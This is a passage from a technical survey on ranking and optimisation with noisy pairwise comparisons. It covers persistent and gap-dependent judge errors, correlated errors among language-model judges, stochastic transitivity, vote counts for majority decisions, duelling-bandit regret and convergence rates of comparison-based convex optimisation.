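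Geissmann, Leucci and colleagues (2025), in *An Optimal Sorting Algorithm for Persistent Random Comparison Faults*, study how accurately a list can be sorted when a judge's errors are random from pair to pair but persistent. Repeating a comparison gives the same answer, so a majority vote doesn't help. No algorithm can reliably sort a long list perfectly under these conditions. If two items are neighbours in the true order, every other item ranks above both or below both, so only their direct comparison can show which is better. A long list has many such pairs, and the judge will almost certainly get some of them wrong.

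The solution is to accept an approximate order. Geissmann and colleagues' algorithm, RiffleSort, inserts items in batches into an almost sorted list and then improves the resulting order. It compares each item with many different items instead of repeating the comparison with one. With high probability, every item ends up within a constant multiple of log n places of its true rank, and no algorithm can guarantee a better rate.

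However, the theorem requires the judge to be right more than 75% of the time, with the same accuracy on every pair. If accuracy can vary freely between pairs, it must stay above 10/11 (about 91%). RiffleSort therefore handles persistent errors but still needs a uniform margin, which a judge with gap-dependent noise doesn't have on near-ties.

How consistently a language model repeats its errors depends partly on its temperature, the setting that controls randomness in its output. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026) reviews earlier work in which open-weight judges run locally repeated themselves exactly at temperature zero but varied substantially above it. Provider-hosted judges can change some verdicts even at temperature zero. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) attributes this to rounding in parallel arithmetic and to how providers batch requests.

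A judge whose verdicts are sampled at random can still repeat the same error. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two OpenAI models each compare 29 pairs of good answers, 50 times per pair, at the default temperature. On average, 13.6% of a judge's verdicts on a pair differed from its most common one. GPT-4o-mini gave the same verdict all 50 times on 8 of the pairs, and GPT-4.1-mini did so on 10. Those verdicts may well be right, but if one is wrong, asking again is unlikely to reveal it.

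Thurstone's model can include both kinds of error. Suppose the judge's error on a pair has a fixed part, which is normal across pairs with standard deviation s₁, and a symmetric random part that changes with every vote. Many votes average out the random part but not the fixed part. The accuracy of the majority, averaged over pairs with gap Δ, therefore approaches Φ(|Δ|/s₁) rather than 1. With s₁ = 1 and a gap of 0.1, this accuracy never exceeds 54%, however many times the judge votes.

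Asking other judges would help if their fixed errors were different, but language models share many of them. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The average correlation between their errors was φ = 0.391. By a standard formula, k such judges are worth

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

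independent ones. This gives about 2.2 for the nine judges and never more than 2.6, however many similar judges one adds. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong on 9.1% of the items. On a separate set of 1,000 pairwise comparisons, the majority was right 92.7% of the time and the best single judge 95.5%, though one needs labelled data to know which judge is best.

*Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* cites a result in which the human voter agreed with a unanimous panel of twelve judges only 60.6% of the time. But each pair had a single human vote, which is itself noisy on close pairs, so the figure does not mean that the judges were wrong 39.4% of the time.

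### Cyclic preferences and stochastic transitivity

Suppose that a third of a population ranks three items in the order x, y, z, another third in the order y, z, x, and the rest in the order z, x, y. An oracle that asks a random member will report that x beats y with probability 2/3, that y beats z with probability 2/3, and that z beats x with probability 2/3. If the items had true values, all three gaps would have to be positive. But

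[v(x) − v(y)] + [v(y) − v(z)] + [v(z) − v(x)] = 0

for any values, so no value scale fits these preferences.

Stochastic transitivity conditions restrict such patterns. Each sets a minimum for the probability that x beats z when x beats y and y beats z, each with probability at least 1/2. The table applies them to an example and lists the model that matches each condition.

| Condition | Probability that x beats z | If the first two are 60% and 80% | Matching model |
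|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | at least 1/2 | at least 50% | gap divided by a dissimilarity that need not obey the triangle inequality |
| Moderate | above the smaller of the two, unless all three are equal | above 60% | gap divided by a true distance |
| Strong | at least the larger of the two, and above it if both exceed 1/2 | above 80% | a win becomes more likely as an item's value rises or its rival's falls |

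Any link that depends only on the gap implies strong transitivity, because the gap between x and z is the sum of the gaps between x and y and between y and z. The choices between rectangles violate it. The larger rectangle beat the similar one 85% of the time, and the two smaller ones were tied at 50%, so the larger one should have beaten the differently shaped one at least 85% of the time instead of 67%. Female túngara frogs, which choose mates by their calls, also violate it. In a study that He and Natenzon cite, they preferred call B to call A in 63% of trials and A to C in 84%, but B to C in only 69%. Both results satisfy moderate transitivity, so a model with distances can fit them.

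A 1992 review by Mellers and colleagues found that choices frequently violate strong transitivity but often satisfy the weak and moderate conditions, with a few exceptions. Brocai and Becker found no cycles in their language-model judges. Similarity therefore seems to be a more common problem than cycles, at least for individual judges. Pooled votes are more likely to contain cycles, since the population in the example has one even though every member's ranking is consistent. The random-preference model, which did well in the experiments on gambles, allows cycles for the same reason.

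If the majority preferences among x, y and z form a cycle, no algorithm can be guaranteed to find the best item, because there isn't one. In a knockout tournament where a majority of the population decides each match, the winner then depends on the order of the matches. If x and y meet first, z wins, and if y and z meet first, x wins.

Fitting a Bradley–Terry model hides the problem, since it gives every item a score anyway. Sargent and colleagues point out that when the model is wrong, the scores depend on how often each pair appears in the data. In the example, comparing all pairs equally often makes the three scores equal. If x and y meet more often than the other pairs, x scores highest, and if y and z meet more often, y does. The proposed repair is to give less weight to votes on pairs that the platform selects more often, so that the scores no longer depend on its choice of pairs. This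 makes the target well defined but does not remove the cycle.

Another option is to choose an order that contradicts the fewest answers. Such an order always exists, but there may be more than one. In the example, the three groups' own rankings tie because each contradicts one of the three majority verdicts.

Scheinberg and Xiong optimise without assuming a numerical objective. They look for a point that the oracle ranks no worse than any other allowed point. Since there are no function values, they measure progress by the distance from the set of points exactly as good as the current one to the set of best points. They replace the gradient with the direction perpendicular to the first set, which their method estimates to accuracy ε with on the order of d log(d/ε) comparisons. They assume that preferences are transitive, which rules out cycles, and that the oracle makes no errors. They leave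 out gap-dependent noise because defining it requires function values.

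## How many judgements it takes to settle a pair or rank a list

A judge who is often wrong on close pairs can still settle them by voting many times. The number of votes needed grows with the inverse square of the signal ρ, so under gap-dependent noise it grows without limit as the gap shrinks. Ranking algorithms can avoid most of these votes if the user accepts an item that is nearly the best, or weights each mistake by the gap.

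### A majority vote on one pair

Suppose that a judge gives N independent hard votes on a pair, and that each vote scores +1 if it is right and −1 if it is wrong. The expected average score is ρ, and the majority can be wrong only if the actual average is zero or less. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound for averages of independent bounded quantities, the average falls short of its expected value by t or more with probability at most exp(−Nt²/2). Setting t = ρ gives

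probability of a wrong majority ≤ exp(−Nρ²/2).

To make this probability at most δ, it is enough to collect

N = 2 ln(1/δ) / ρ²

votes. (From here on, δ is an error probability, not the threshold of Ajtai and colleagues.) Heckel, Shah and colleagues (2016), in *Active Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons and when Parametric Assumptions Don't Help*, use the two-item case to explain why inverse squares appear in the cost of ranking. The table applies the formula for 95% certainty. Its last column gives the number of votes that is really enough, calculated from the binomial distribution.

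| Judge | Signal ρ | Votes according to the bound | Smallest number that is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right 60% of the time at any gap (p = 0.1) | 0.2 | 150 | about 67 |
| Logistic, gap 3 | 0.905 | 8 | 1 |
| Logistic, gap 1 | 0.462 | 29 | 11 |
| Logistic, gap 0.1 | 0.050 | 2,400 | about 1,080 |
| Logistic, gap 0.01 | 0.005 | 240,000 | about 108,000 |

The bound is about twice the number of votes needed on hard pairs, but both columns grow a hundredfold when a small gap shrinks tenfold. No other way of using independent votes avoids this growth. *On Sample Complexity Upper and Lower Bounds for Exact Ranking* (Ren, Liu and Shroff, 2019) starts from a lower bound of the same order for any method that must be right with probability 1 − δ on every pair.

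In practice nobody knows ρ in advance, so nobody can calculate N. One can instead check after each vote whether the lead is already convincing. Wang and Ding (2026), in *Tree-Guided Identify-Then-Exploit*, stop after n votes if the leader's share exceeds one half by more than

√( ln(2n(n + 1)/δ) / (2n) ).

This threshold is high enough that the wrong item is unlikely to cross it, however long the voting lasts. At a gap of 0.1 on the logistic curve, the test takes roughly 19,000 votes, compared with 2,400 when the gap is known. Better tests need only about ln ln(1/ρ) times as many votes as when the gap is known. At an exact tie, the test runs forever with probability at least 1 − δ.

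### When repetition has a fixed price

Under uniform-margin noise, the signal is at least 2p on every pair, so ln(1/δ)/(2p²) votes are enough whatever the gap. A procedure designed for an oracle that never errs is therefore easy to adapt. If it makes at most m comparisons and each is replaced with a majority vote whose error probability is Q/m, the probability that any majority is wrong is at most Q.

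For example, finding the best of 1,000 items takes 999 exact comparisons. With p = 0.1 and Q = 0.05, each comparison needs 496 votes, or about 495,000 in total. The number of votes per comparison grows only with the logarithm of m. *Near-Optimal Smooth Convex Optimization with a Comparison Oracle* (Richtárik and Mahran, 2026) uses this argument to extend a fast optimisation method from exact comparisons to an oracle with a known uniform margin.

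With a smooth link, ρ is about 2γ|Δ| near a tie, so settling a pair takes about

ln(1/δ) / (2γ²Δ²)

votes. Any fixed number of votes is too small for some pairs. If accuracy exceeds 1/2 by only c|Δ|^β, the cost grows as |Δ|^(−2β), so at β = 2 a gap ten times smaller requires 10,000 times as many votes.

With a fixed number of votes, the accuracy of the majority still depends on the gap. On the logistic curve, the majority of 151 votes is right at least 95% of the time when the gap is 0.4 or more, but only about 73% of the time at a gap of 0.1 and 52% at a gap of 0.01. The majority therefore behaves like another oracle with gap-dependent noise, whose slope at the tie is about 0.8√N times the original. For N = 151, the slope rises from 0.25 to about 2.45. But accuracy at the tie is still 1/2, and β is still 1, so repetition never produces a uniform margin.

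### Sorting with a uniform margin

Sorting n items takes on the order of n log n comparisons if every comparison is correct. If comparisons are noisy, replacing each one with a majority vote over repeated comparisons raises this to n log² n. *Computing with Noisy Information* (Feige, Raghavan and colleagues, 1994) shows that a better algorithm avoids the extra logarithm. With a fixed margin, sorting takes on the order of n log(n/Q) comparisons, where Q is the allowed probability of failure, and finding the maximum takes on the order of n log(1/Q).

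Their method for finding the maximum works like a knockout tournament in which each game is one judgement. Matches are one game long in the first round and get two games longer with every round after that. Half the teams drop out each round, so there are fewer of the longer matches, and the total stays below 3n games for n teams. With 1,024 teams, there are 3,049 games. If the better team wins each game 90% of the time, the best team wins the tournament about 86% of the time, compared with 35% if every match is a single game. The method saves judgements because the best team has to win only its own ten matches, and the other results don't have to be right.

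Sorting requires more care because every item has to end up in the right place. Feige and colleagues insert the items one at a time, using a binary search that can backtrack. At each step the algorithm checks whether the new item lies in the current interval of the sorted list, then moves to the half that seems to contain it, or returns to the previous interval if the check fails. A constant number of votes makes each step right with high probability (15/16 in the version that Ren and colleagues use), so wrong turns are rare, and later steps undo them. The search reaches the right position in a number of steps proportional to log n. *Optimal Bounds for Noisy Sorting* sharpened this result, giving upper and lower bounds that approach the number of comparisons ordinary sorting needs as the error rate goes to zero.

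Braverman and Mossel (2007), in *Noisy sorting without resampling*, consider the case in which each pair gets only one answer, as when two football teams meet once in a season. They choose the order that contradicts the fewest answers. An order that disagrees with the true one on m pairs can fit the answers at least as well as the true order only if at least half of the answers on those pairs are wrong, which has probability at most exp(−2mp²). This is the majority-vote bound again, with ρ = 2p and the votes spread over m different pairs. An order far from the truth disagrees with it on many pairs, so it is unlikely to be chosen.

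With high probability, the chosen order places every item within O(log n) places of its true position, as RiffleSort does, and the average error is a constant number of places. This holds for any margin p > 0, not just for accuracies above 75%. However, the computing time is n raised to a power proportional to 1/p⁴, so the algorithm is impractical for small margins even though it uses few comparisons.

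### Ranking when the gaps differ

Ren and colleagues study exact ranking without assuming a known margin. They measure each pair by how far its win probability is from 1/2, which is ρ/2. Let ρᵢ be the smallest signal between item i and any other item. Their algorithm finds the whole order with probability at least 1 − δ, using at most a constant multiple of

Σᵢ (1/ρᵢ²) · [ ln(n/δ) + ln ln(1/ρᵢ) ]

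comparisons. It does not need to know the gaps. To insert an item, it guesses a value for the smallest signal and searches with enough votes for that guess. If the guess is too high, the search is designed to return "unsure" instead of a wrong position, and the algorithm tries again with a lower guess.

The sum improves on treating every pair as if it were the hardest. Suppose 100 items are spaced 1 apart on the logistic scale, except for two neighbours that differ by only 0.01. Ignoring logarithms, the sum is about 80,000, compared with 4,000,000 if every item had a signal as small as the closest pair's. The closest pair still accounts for more than 99% of the 80,000.

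Lists with many near ties take more judgements to rank. If n items are evenly spaced over a fixed range, neighbours differ by about 1/n, and the number of judgements needed for an exact ranking grows as n³ times logarithmic factors. Doubling the list multiplies that number by at least eight, while under a uniform margin the number only slightly more than doubles.

Under strong stochastic transitivity and some mild conditions, Ren and colleagues prove that any algorithm needs a number of judgements of at least the same order. This lower bound holds even for an algorithm that knows the data follow the Bradley–Terry model. It also holds when the judge picks a favourite from several items at a time, under that model's standard extension to larger sets.

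Heckel and colleagues reach a similar conclusion with a different definition of rank. They score each item by its probability of beating a randomly chosen opponent, and estimate that score by comparing the item with random opponents. As long as no win probability is close to 0 or 1, knowing that the data follow a Bradley–Terry or Thurstone model reduces the number of comparisons needed by at most a logarithmic factor. Relying on the model can also be risky. When they replaced some win probabilities in a simulated Bradley–Terry model with random numbers, two methods designed for Bradley–Terry data failed very often, while their own method kept working.

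If the user wants only the top k items, the number of judgements each item needs depends on how far its score is from the cut-off. When k = 10, a near tie between the second and third items is irrelevant, but one between the tenth and eleventh takes many judgements to settle.

Random opponents are a poor choice under a uniform margin, where every better item wins with probability exactly 1/2 + p. The scores of neighbours then differ by only 2p/(n − 1), and Ren and colleagues calculate that the scoring method needs on the order of n³ log n comparisons. Direct comparisons need only n log n because the judge tells neighbours apart as well as it tells the first item from the last. Under a smooth link with evenly spaced values, both approaches need about n³ comparisons.

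### Finding only the best item

A Condorcet winner is an item that beats every other item with probability above 1/2. The remaining items may form cycles. If an algorithm proves that an item is the winner by comparing it with each rival, the number of comparisons needed is proportional to the sum of 1/ρ² over the rivals, and one close runner-up can account for most of them.

Saad, Thuot and Verzelen (2026), in *The Sampling Complexity of Condorcet Winner Identification in Dueling Bandits*, avoid some of these near ties. To rule out an item, it is enough to show that it loses to some other item, which need not be the winner. Komiyama, Honda and colleagues (2015), in *Regret Lower Bound and Optimal Algorithm in Dueling Bandit Problem*, give a four-item example. Item 1 beats each of the others 60% of the time, while 2 beats 3, 3 beats 4 and 4 beats 2, each 90% of the time. By the majority-vote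 bound, it takes 150 votes to show that item 1 beats item 2, but only 10 to show that item 4 does.

The difficulty is knowing which opponent to use. If only s of the n items clearly beat an item, finding one of them by trial and error takes about n/s attempts. Saad and colleagues therefore divide the comparisons into exploration, which finds a strong opponent for each losing item, and certification, which confirms that the opponent is stronger. Using a weaker but more common opponent reduces exploration and increases certification. Their algorithm finds a good balance without knowing the win probabilities, and they prove lower bounds that match the number of comparisons it uses up to logarithmic factors.

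This method does not help under an ordinary link function. If accuracy depends only on the gap, the best item is every other item's strongest opponent because it has the highest value. The runner-up's strongest opponent is therefore the item it nearly ties with, and the number of judgements needed remains the sum of 1/ρ² over the rivals. The method could help with judges who find similar items easier to compare. A third item might lose narrowly to the best one but clearly beat a runner-up that closely resembles it, like the dominating lottery in He and Natenzon's example.

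Wang and Ding's algorithm finds the Condorcet winner with on the order of

(n/ρ²) · [ ln(1/δ) + ln(1/ρ) ]

comparisons, where ρ is the smallest signal of any pair. It divides the items into blocks of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, holds a knockout tournament in each, and matches each block's winner against the current champion. As in the basketball tournament, only the comparisons that involve the best item have to be right.

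In the basic version, a tournament match between two exactly equal poor items may never end, even though its result doesn't matter. Wang and Ding solve this by giving the algorithm a lower limit on the winner's own signals, which lets it cap the number of votes in every match.

### Accepting an item within ε of the best

A cap on votes per pair also makes sense when the user will accept any item whose value is within ε of the best. Let ρ(ε) be the signal at a gap of ε. After 2 ln(1/δ)/ρ(ε)² votes, the algorithm keeps whichever item leads. If the gap is ε or more, the leader is the better item with probability at least 1 − δ. If the gap is smaller, a mistake loses less than ε in value. This restores a fixed number of votes per pair under gap-dependent noise, which is 2,400 for ε = 0.1 on the logistic curve at 95% certainty.

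With enough votes to make every majority on the wider gaps correct, the capped vote behaves like an oracle in the threshold model, so algorithms for that model can use it. The method of Ajtai and colleagues finds an item within two thresholds of the best. The algorithm of Addanki and colleagues returns an item within three thresholds of the best, using only on the order of n log²(1/δ) comparisons. In their version of the model, which uses a factor of 1 + μ, the result is within a factor of (1 + μ)³ of the maximum, or at least 75% of it when μ = 0.1.

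In a knockout tournament with a tolerance of ε per match, the best item may lose to a slightly worse one, which may then lose to one slightly worse still. After ten rounds, the winner could be almost 10ε below the best. Using a smaller tolerance in later rounds limits this loss. If the tolerance shrinks in proportion to 2^(−k/3) in round k, the tolerances add up to a constant multiple of the first one. The votes per match grow as 2^(2k/3), but the number of matches falls as 2^(−k), so later rounds still use fewer votes in total. For a fixed δ, the whole tournament takes on the order of n/ε² votes.

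Approximate ranking of a whole list works similarly. Ren and colleagues describe methods that produce a ranking in which no item is above one that beats it with probability greater than 1/2 + ε. Under two regularity conditions on the win probabilities, these methods take on the order of (n/ε²) log(n/δ) comparisons, so the number of comparisons no longer depends on the gap between the closest neighbours. Here ε is a difference in win probability, which near a tie is γ times the difference in value. *Approximate Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons* (2018) instead divides the items approximately into groups of chosen sizes, and finds that when many items are of similar quality, this can be feasible even though an exact ranking is not.

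An approximate answer is no use when the exact order decides the outcome. Ren and colleagues give the example of an election, where a few votes can change the winner. They also suggest running an exact and an approximate method side by side and taking the answer from whichever finishes first, to avoid unnecessary judgements when the gaps are wide.

### Charging each mistake by its gap

Duelling bandit algorithms learn while their choices are in use, as when a search engine tries out ranking functions on its users. In each of T rounds, the algorithm shows two items and observes which one wins. Its regret is the total loss from the rounds in which it did not pair the best item with itself.

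Komiyama and colleagues calculate each round's regret by taking the best item's win probability against each of the two items shown, subtracting 1/2, and averaging the two results. The regret is ρ/4 when the best item is compared with an item against which its signal is ρ, and ρ/2 when that inferior item is shown in both positions.

They prove that any algorithm that performs well on every problem of this kind must gather enough evidence against each inferior item. If it uses only duels with the best item, it needs at least about ln T / d of them in the long run. Here d is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the judge's votes and a fair coin, a measure of how much evidence one vote provides. For small signals d is about ρ²/2, so the number of comparisons is about

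2 ln T / ρ².

This is the majority-vote formula with δ = 1/T. Each comparison costs ρ/4, so the regret from ruling out the item is about

(2 ln T / ρ²) · (ρ/4) = ln T / (2ρ).

One factor of ρ cancels because comparing two nearly equal items adds little regret. With several inferior items, the regret is the sum of such terms, as in the bounds that *Batched Dueling Bandits* (2022) reviews.

The algorithm can instead leave the pair unresolved. Even if it showed the inferior item in both positions in every round, its regret would be only ρT/2. The table compares the two options for ten million rounds and a logistic judge.

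| Gap Δ | Comparisons to rule out the inferior item | Regret from those comparisons | Regret from always showing the inferior item |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 13,000 | 160 | 250,000 |
| 0.01 | 1.3 million | 1,600 | 25,000 |
| 0.001 | 129 million | 16,000 | 2,500 |
| 0.0001 | 13 billion | 160,000 | 250 |

At a gap of 0.01, finding out which item is better is clearly worthwhile. At 0.001, finding out would take more comparisons than there are rounds, and choosing the wrong item throughout would add less regret than making the comparisons. The two options give equal regret, about 6,300, at a gap of about 0.0025. If the algorithm could always take the option with less regret, its regret would therefore never exceed √(T ln T)/2, however small the gap.

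Real preference data contain such near ties. Komiyama and colleagues reproduce win probabilities for six ranking functions in the search engine of an archive of scientific papers. The best function beats the others between 54% and 61% of the time. By the majority-vote bound, settling its closest contest with 95% certainty would take 936 votes. The fourth and sixth functions are tied to two decimal places, but the algorithm does not have to determine which is better, since the first function beats both.

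*Contextual Bandits and Imitation Learning with Preference-Based Active Queries* (Sekhari, Sridharan and colleagues, 2023) gives separate bounds on the number of questions an algorithm asks and on its regret, the loss from choosing worse actions. The best action depends on a context, such as a user's request, and the algorithm decides in each round whether to ask an expert. It keeps a set of preference functions that fit the answers so far, and asks only if they give different best actions. Let Δ be the smallest gap between the best action and any other in any context, and let D measure the complexity of the set of functions. Over T rounds, up to factors that don't depend on the gap, the regret is at most the smaller of √T and D/Δ, and the number of questions is at most the smaller of T and D²/Δ². If Δ is tiny, the algorithm may ask in every round, but its regret still grows only as √T.

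This protection disappears if all mistakes count equally. Wang and Ding also study a version of regret that grows by 1 every round unless the algorithm shows the best item in both positions. Ruling out a rival at a gap of 0.01 over ten million rounds then adds about 1.3 million to the regret instead of 1,600.

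## How the flatness of the error curve slows convex optimisation

An algorithm minimising a convex function compares points ever closer to the minimum, where the function is nearly flat, so the gaps between their values shrink. This has little effect under uniform-margin noise, and the error can fall exponentially with the number of comparisons. Under gap-dependent noise, the error falls only as a power of that number, and the flatness exponent β determines the power.

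A function is convex if a straight line between two points on its graph never passes below the graph. It is strongly convex if it also curves upwards everywhere at no less than some fixed rate λ > 0. Let x* be the lowest point and call f(x) − f(x*) the error at x. If f is both smooth and strongly convex, then at distance r from x*

λr²/2 ≤ f(x) − f(x*) ≤ Lr²/2.

Two points within r of the minimum therefore differ in value by at most Lr²/2. When the search halves its distance from the minimum, this maximum gap shrinks to a quarter, and a judge with a smooth link must cast about sixteen times as many votes to show which point is lower.

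### What the exponent measures

The exponent β comes from Jamieson and colleagues' condition that accuracy is at least 1/2 + min(a, c|Δ|^β), where β = 0 is the uniform margin. They also derive β for a judge that sees each function value with independent random noise and reports which one looks smaller. Normal noise, as in Thurstone's model, gives β = 1. Noise with a sharp enough peak at zero gives values between 0 and 1, because the judge usually perceives both values almost exactly and occasionally misjudges one badly, so its accuracy rises steeply as the gap grows from zero.

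### A search in one dimension

Suppose f(x) = 16(x − m)² and the unknown minimum m lies somewhere in an interval of width w. The search compares f at the midpoint of the interval with f at the points a quarter of the width to its left and right. If f is higher at the left point than at the midpoint, the minimum can't be further left than that point, so the search discards the left quarter. If f is lower at the left point, the search discards the right half. The comparison on the right works the same way, so settling either comparison removes at least a quarter of the interval.

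One of the two comparisons may be an exact tie, which no number of votes can settle. Jamieson and colleagues use strong convexity to avoid this problem. At three equally spaced points a distance h apart, the two outer values exceed the middle one by a total of at least λh², so at least one of them exceeds it by at least λh²/2. In the example, this guaranteed gap is w². The search can alternate between the two comparisons and stop as soon as one is settled.

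The table gives the number of votes needed, according to the majority-vote bound, to decide a comparison with gap w² with 95% certainty. The last column is for a judge whose accuracy is 1/2 + Δ²/4.

| Width w | Largest error at the midpoint | Guaranteed gap | Uniform margin, p = 0.1 | Logistic link (β = 1) | Flat link (β = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1 | 150 | 29 | 24 |
| 0.32 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 150 | 2,400 | 240,000 |
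| 0.1 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 150 | 240,000 | 2.4 billion |
| 0.032 | 0.004 | 0.001 | 150 | 24 million | 24 trillion |

Each row is four steps of the search below the previous one, since (3/4)⁴ is about 0.32. With the uniform margin, four steps take at most 1,200 votes, counting both comparisons, and divide the largest possible error by ten. Another 1,200 votes divide it by ten again, so the error falls exponentially. (A long search needs more than 95% certainty at each step, which adds a logarithmic factor.)

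With the logistic judge, each tenfold reduction in error takes a hundred times as many votes as the one before, so the last few reductions use nearly all the votes. For a general β > 0, the number of votes needed to reach error ε grows as ε^(−2β). Equivalently, the error after T votes is of order T^(−1/(2β)), which is 1/√T for β = 1 but only T^(−1/4) for β = 2.

### Upper and lower bounds in many dimensions

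Jamieson and colleagues prove that these rates apply to more than one search method. The next table gives their bounds on the expected error after T comparisons in d dimensions, for smooth and strongly convex functions. It omits constant factors, and the last column also omits logarithmic factors. C stands for constants that do not depend on T or d.

| Exponent | Error that no method can beat in the worst case | Error that their method guarantees |
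|---|---|---|
| β = 0 | exp(−CT/d) | exp(−C√(T/d)) |
| β > 0 | (d/T)^(1/(2β)) | d · (d/T)^(1/(2β)) |

The proof of the lower bound for β > 0 places the minimum at one of at least 2^(d/8) corners of a small box, chosen so that any two differ in many coordinates. Picking the wrong corner produces an error of some size ε, and no two points in the box differ in value by much more than ε, so one vote provides evidence of order ε^(2β) at most. Identifying the right corner among so many requires evidence of order d. The number of votes T must therefore be at least of order d/ε^(2β), which rearranges to the bound in the table.

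Their method picks a coordinate at random, searches along it much as in the one-dimensional example, and repeats. It needs on the order of d searches, ignoring logarithmic factors. Errors in the coordinates add up, so each search must resolve gaps of about ε/d instead of ε. This gives a total of d · (d/ε)^(2β) comparisons and explains the extra factor of d in the last column. The method does not require β as an input, because it repeats each comparison until the answer is clear.

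At β = 1 the error falls as 1/√T, which is also the best possible rate in T for methods that observe noisy function values. Keeping only the order of two noisy values therefore does not worsen the rate. Noisy gradients allow an error of order 1/T, which comparisons match only at β = 1/2. For β > 1, comparisons are worse than noisy values.

### Comparing points far from the minimum

The search may be able to avoid the lower bound if f is known to be a perfectly symmetric bowl, because it then does not have to compare points near the minimum. In the one-dimensional example, let c be the current guess and compare c − 1/2 with c + 1/2. The gap is 32|c − m|, while the error at c is 16(c − m)². At an error of 0.04, the gap is 1.6 instead of the 0.01 in the table, and a logistic judge can decide the comparison with about 14 votes. As the error ε shrinks, this gap falls only as √ε, so the number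 of votes grows as 1/ε instead of 1/ε².

The proof by Jamieson and colleagues excludes this trick because it confines all comparisons to the box, which shrinks as T grows. *On the Complexity of Bandit and Derivative-Free Stochastic Convex Optimization* (2012) finds that this lower bound only appears to conflict with its own analysis of quadratic functions. Richtárik and Mahran likewise note that the bound doesn't directly cover methods that may compare any two points.

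However, the trick depends on symmetry. If one side of the bowl is a little steeper than the other, two distant points can have equal values although the minimum is not halfway between them. For smooth, strongly convex functions in general, the 2012 analysis of noisy function values shows that the best attainable error is exactly of order d/√T. *Regret Analysis for Continuous Dueling Bandit* (2017) extends a lower bound of this kind to comparisons. One Thurstone comparison can be simulated by observing two function values with standard normal noise and reporting which is smaller. Any method that uses T comparisons can therefore be run with 2T noisy values, so it cannot beat the lower bound for noisy values. Because the functions in this argument are defined on a ball of fixed size, the slow rate at β = 1 is not caused just by the shrinking box, although it may not apply to functions with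 a known special shape.

### Later methods

The coordinate searches rely on strong convexity to rule out long flat stretches. Saha, Koren and Mansour (2021), in *Dueling Convex Optimization*, drop that requirement but assume a uniform margin. Their method picks a random direction u, compares x + hu with x − hu for a small h, and takes a step of fixed length towards the better point. The average step points straight downhill, with a length between 1/(20√d) and 1/√d of the full step, although any single step is mostly sideways. The method corrects for errors by repeating each comparison on the order of 1/p² times. The distance h must shrink at least as fast as ε^(3/2), so nearly all the comparisons are between almost equal values. Under a uniform margin this requires no extra repetitions, but with a logistic judge most of the answers would be nearly random.

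In their later work on general preferences, Saha and colleagues use the same random directions for β ≥ 1. Their exponent, the lowest power of Δ in the series for the signal ρ near zero, equals β. The method uses one vote per direction and steps towards the winner, and the errors average out over many steps. The average step still points downhill, but its length is proportional to ‖∇f‖^β, so at β = 2 progress is a hundred times slower when the gradient is ten times smaller.

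They prove that order ε^(−4β) comparisons are enough for smooth convex functions, and order ε^(−2β) if the function is also strongly convex. The difference comes from how flat the function can be at error ε. If the search starts at distance R from the minimum, convexity alone guarantees only a gradient of about ε/R. The distance h between the compared points must also be of order ε, or the function's curvature would distort the answer, so the resulting gaps are of order ε². With strong convexity, the gradient is at least of order √ε and h can be of the same order, so the gaps are of order ε. In both cases, the number of comparisons grows as the gap to the power −2β.

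At β = 1, the rate of ε^(−4) can be improved for at least one link, since a rate of ε^(−3) has been proved for the logistic link. Even ε^(−3) may be improvable, because the lower bound for normal noise is only of order ε^(−2). Jamieson and colleagues mention a method for noisy function values that matches this lower bound's dependence on ε, although the method's error bound contains a factor of d¹⁶.

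The next table lists the number of comparisons each method needs to reach error ε. It leaves out constants such as L, λ and R, and also logarithmic factors except where they are the only dependence on ε.

| Method | Noise | Smooth convex | Smooth and strongly convex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinate searches, Jamieson and colleagues | β = 0 | not covered | d log²(1/ε) |
| Coordinate searches, Jamieson and colleagues | β > 0 | not covered | d^(2β+1) / ε^(2β) |
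| Random directions with repeated votes, Saha and colleagues | uniform margin p | d / (p²ε) | (d/p²) log(1/ε) |
| Random directions with single votes, Saha and colleagues | β ≥ 1 | d^(2β+1) / ε^(4β), or d²/ε³ for the logistic link | d^(2β+1) / ε^(2β) |
| Plane searches, Richtárik and Mahran | exact | d / √ε | not treated separately |

Richtárik and Mahran's method, from November 2026, is the fastest in the table for functions that are only convex. In each round it uses comparisons to estimate the direction of the gradient and searches along it. It then searches the plane through the starting point spanned by the latest point's displacement from the start and the sum of all the directions estimated so far. For ε between LR²/d² and LR²/32, no comparison method can be faster by more than a logarithmic factor.

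Majority votes extend the method to judges whose accuracy exceeds 1/2 by a uniform margin, but they are not enough when accuracy approaches 1/2 at a tie. Richtárik and Mahran list the best possible number of comparisons in that case as an open problem. By their figures, for LR² = 1 and a target error of 0.01, the plane search must come within about 5 · 10⁻²³ of the lowest value on the part of the plane it searches. A logistic judge would need about 10⁴⁶ votes to settle one pair with that gap. A method for gap-dependent noise would have to avoid such fine comparisons.

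Papers that state the general condition don't always prove their results for every β. Cai and colleagues, for example, define their judge with a general exponent but analyse only β = 0, as Chen and colleagues point out.

### The same split in classification

Statisticians had already studied the difference between bounded and unbounded noise in classification, where a learner predicts a yes-or-no label for each input x. The label is "yes" with probability η(x). The best possible rule predicts "yes" wherever η(x) > 1/2, so labels are least informative near the boundary where η(x) = 1/2.

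*Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory* (2025) defines Massart's noise condition as requiring |η(x) − 1/2| to be at least some fixed positive constant for almost every input. This is the uniform margin, applied to labels instead of comparisons. Tsybakov's condition allows labels to approach coin flips but limits the share of inputs with 0 < |η(x) − 1/2| ≤ t to at most a constant times t^α. A larger α allows fewer inputs whose labels are close to coin flips, and Massart's condition is the limit as α goes to infinity.

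The two exponents are closely related. Suppose inputs are spread evenly over an interval and the boundary is a single threshold θ, with |η(x) − 1/2| = c|x − θ|^β. Then η(x) is within t of 1/2 when x is within (t/c)^(1/β) of θ, so α = 1/β. At β = 2, reducing t a hundredfold reduces the share of such inputs only tenfold. *Optimal exponential bounds on the accuracy of classification* (2011) gives an equivalent form of Tsybakov's condition with an exponent κ, which is 1 under bounded noise. In the threshold example, κ = β + 1, and Jamieson and colleagues originally wrote the exponent in their condition on comparisons as κ − 1.

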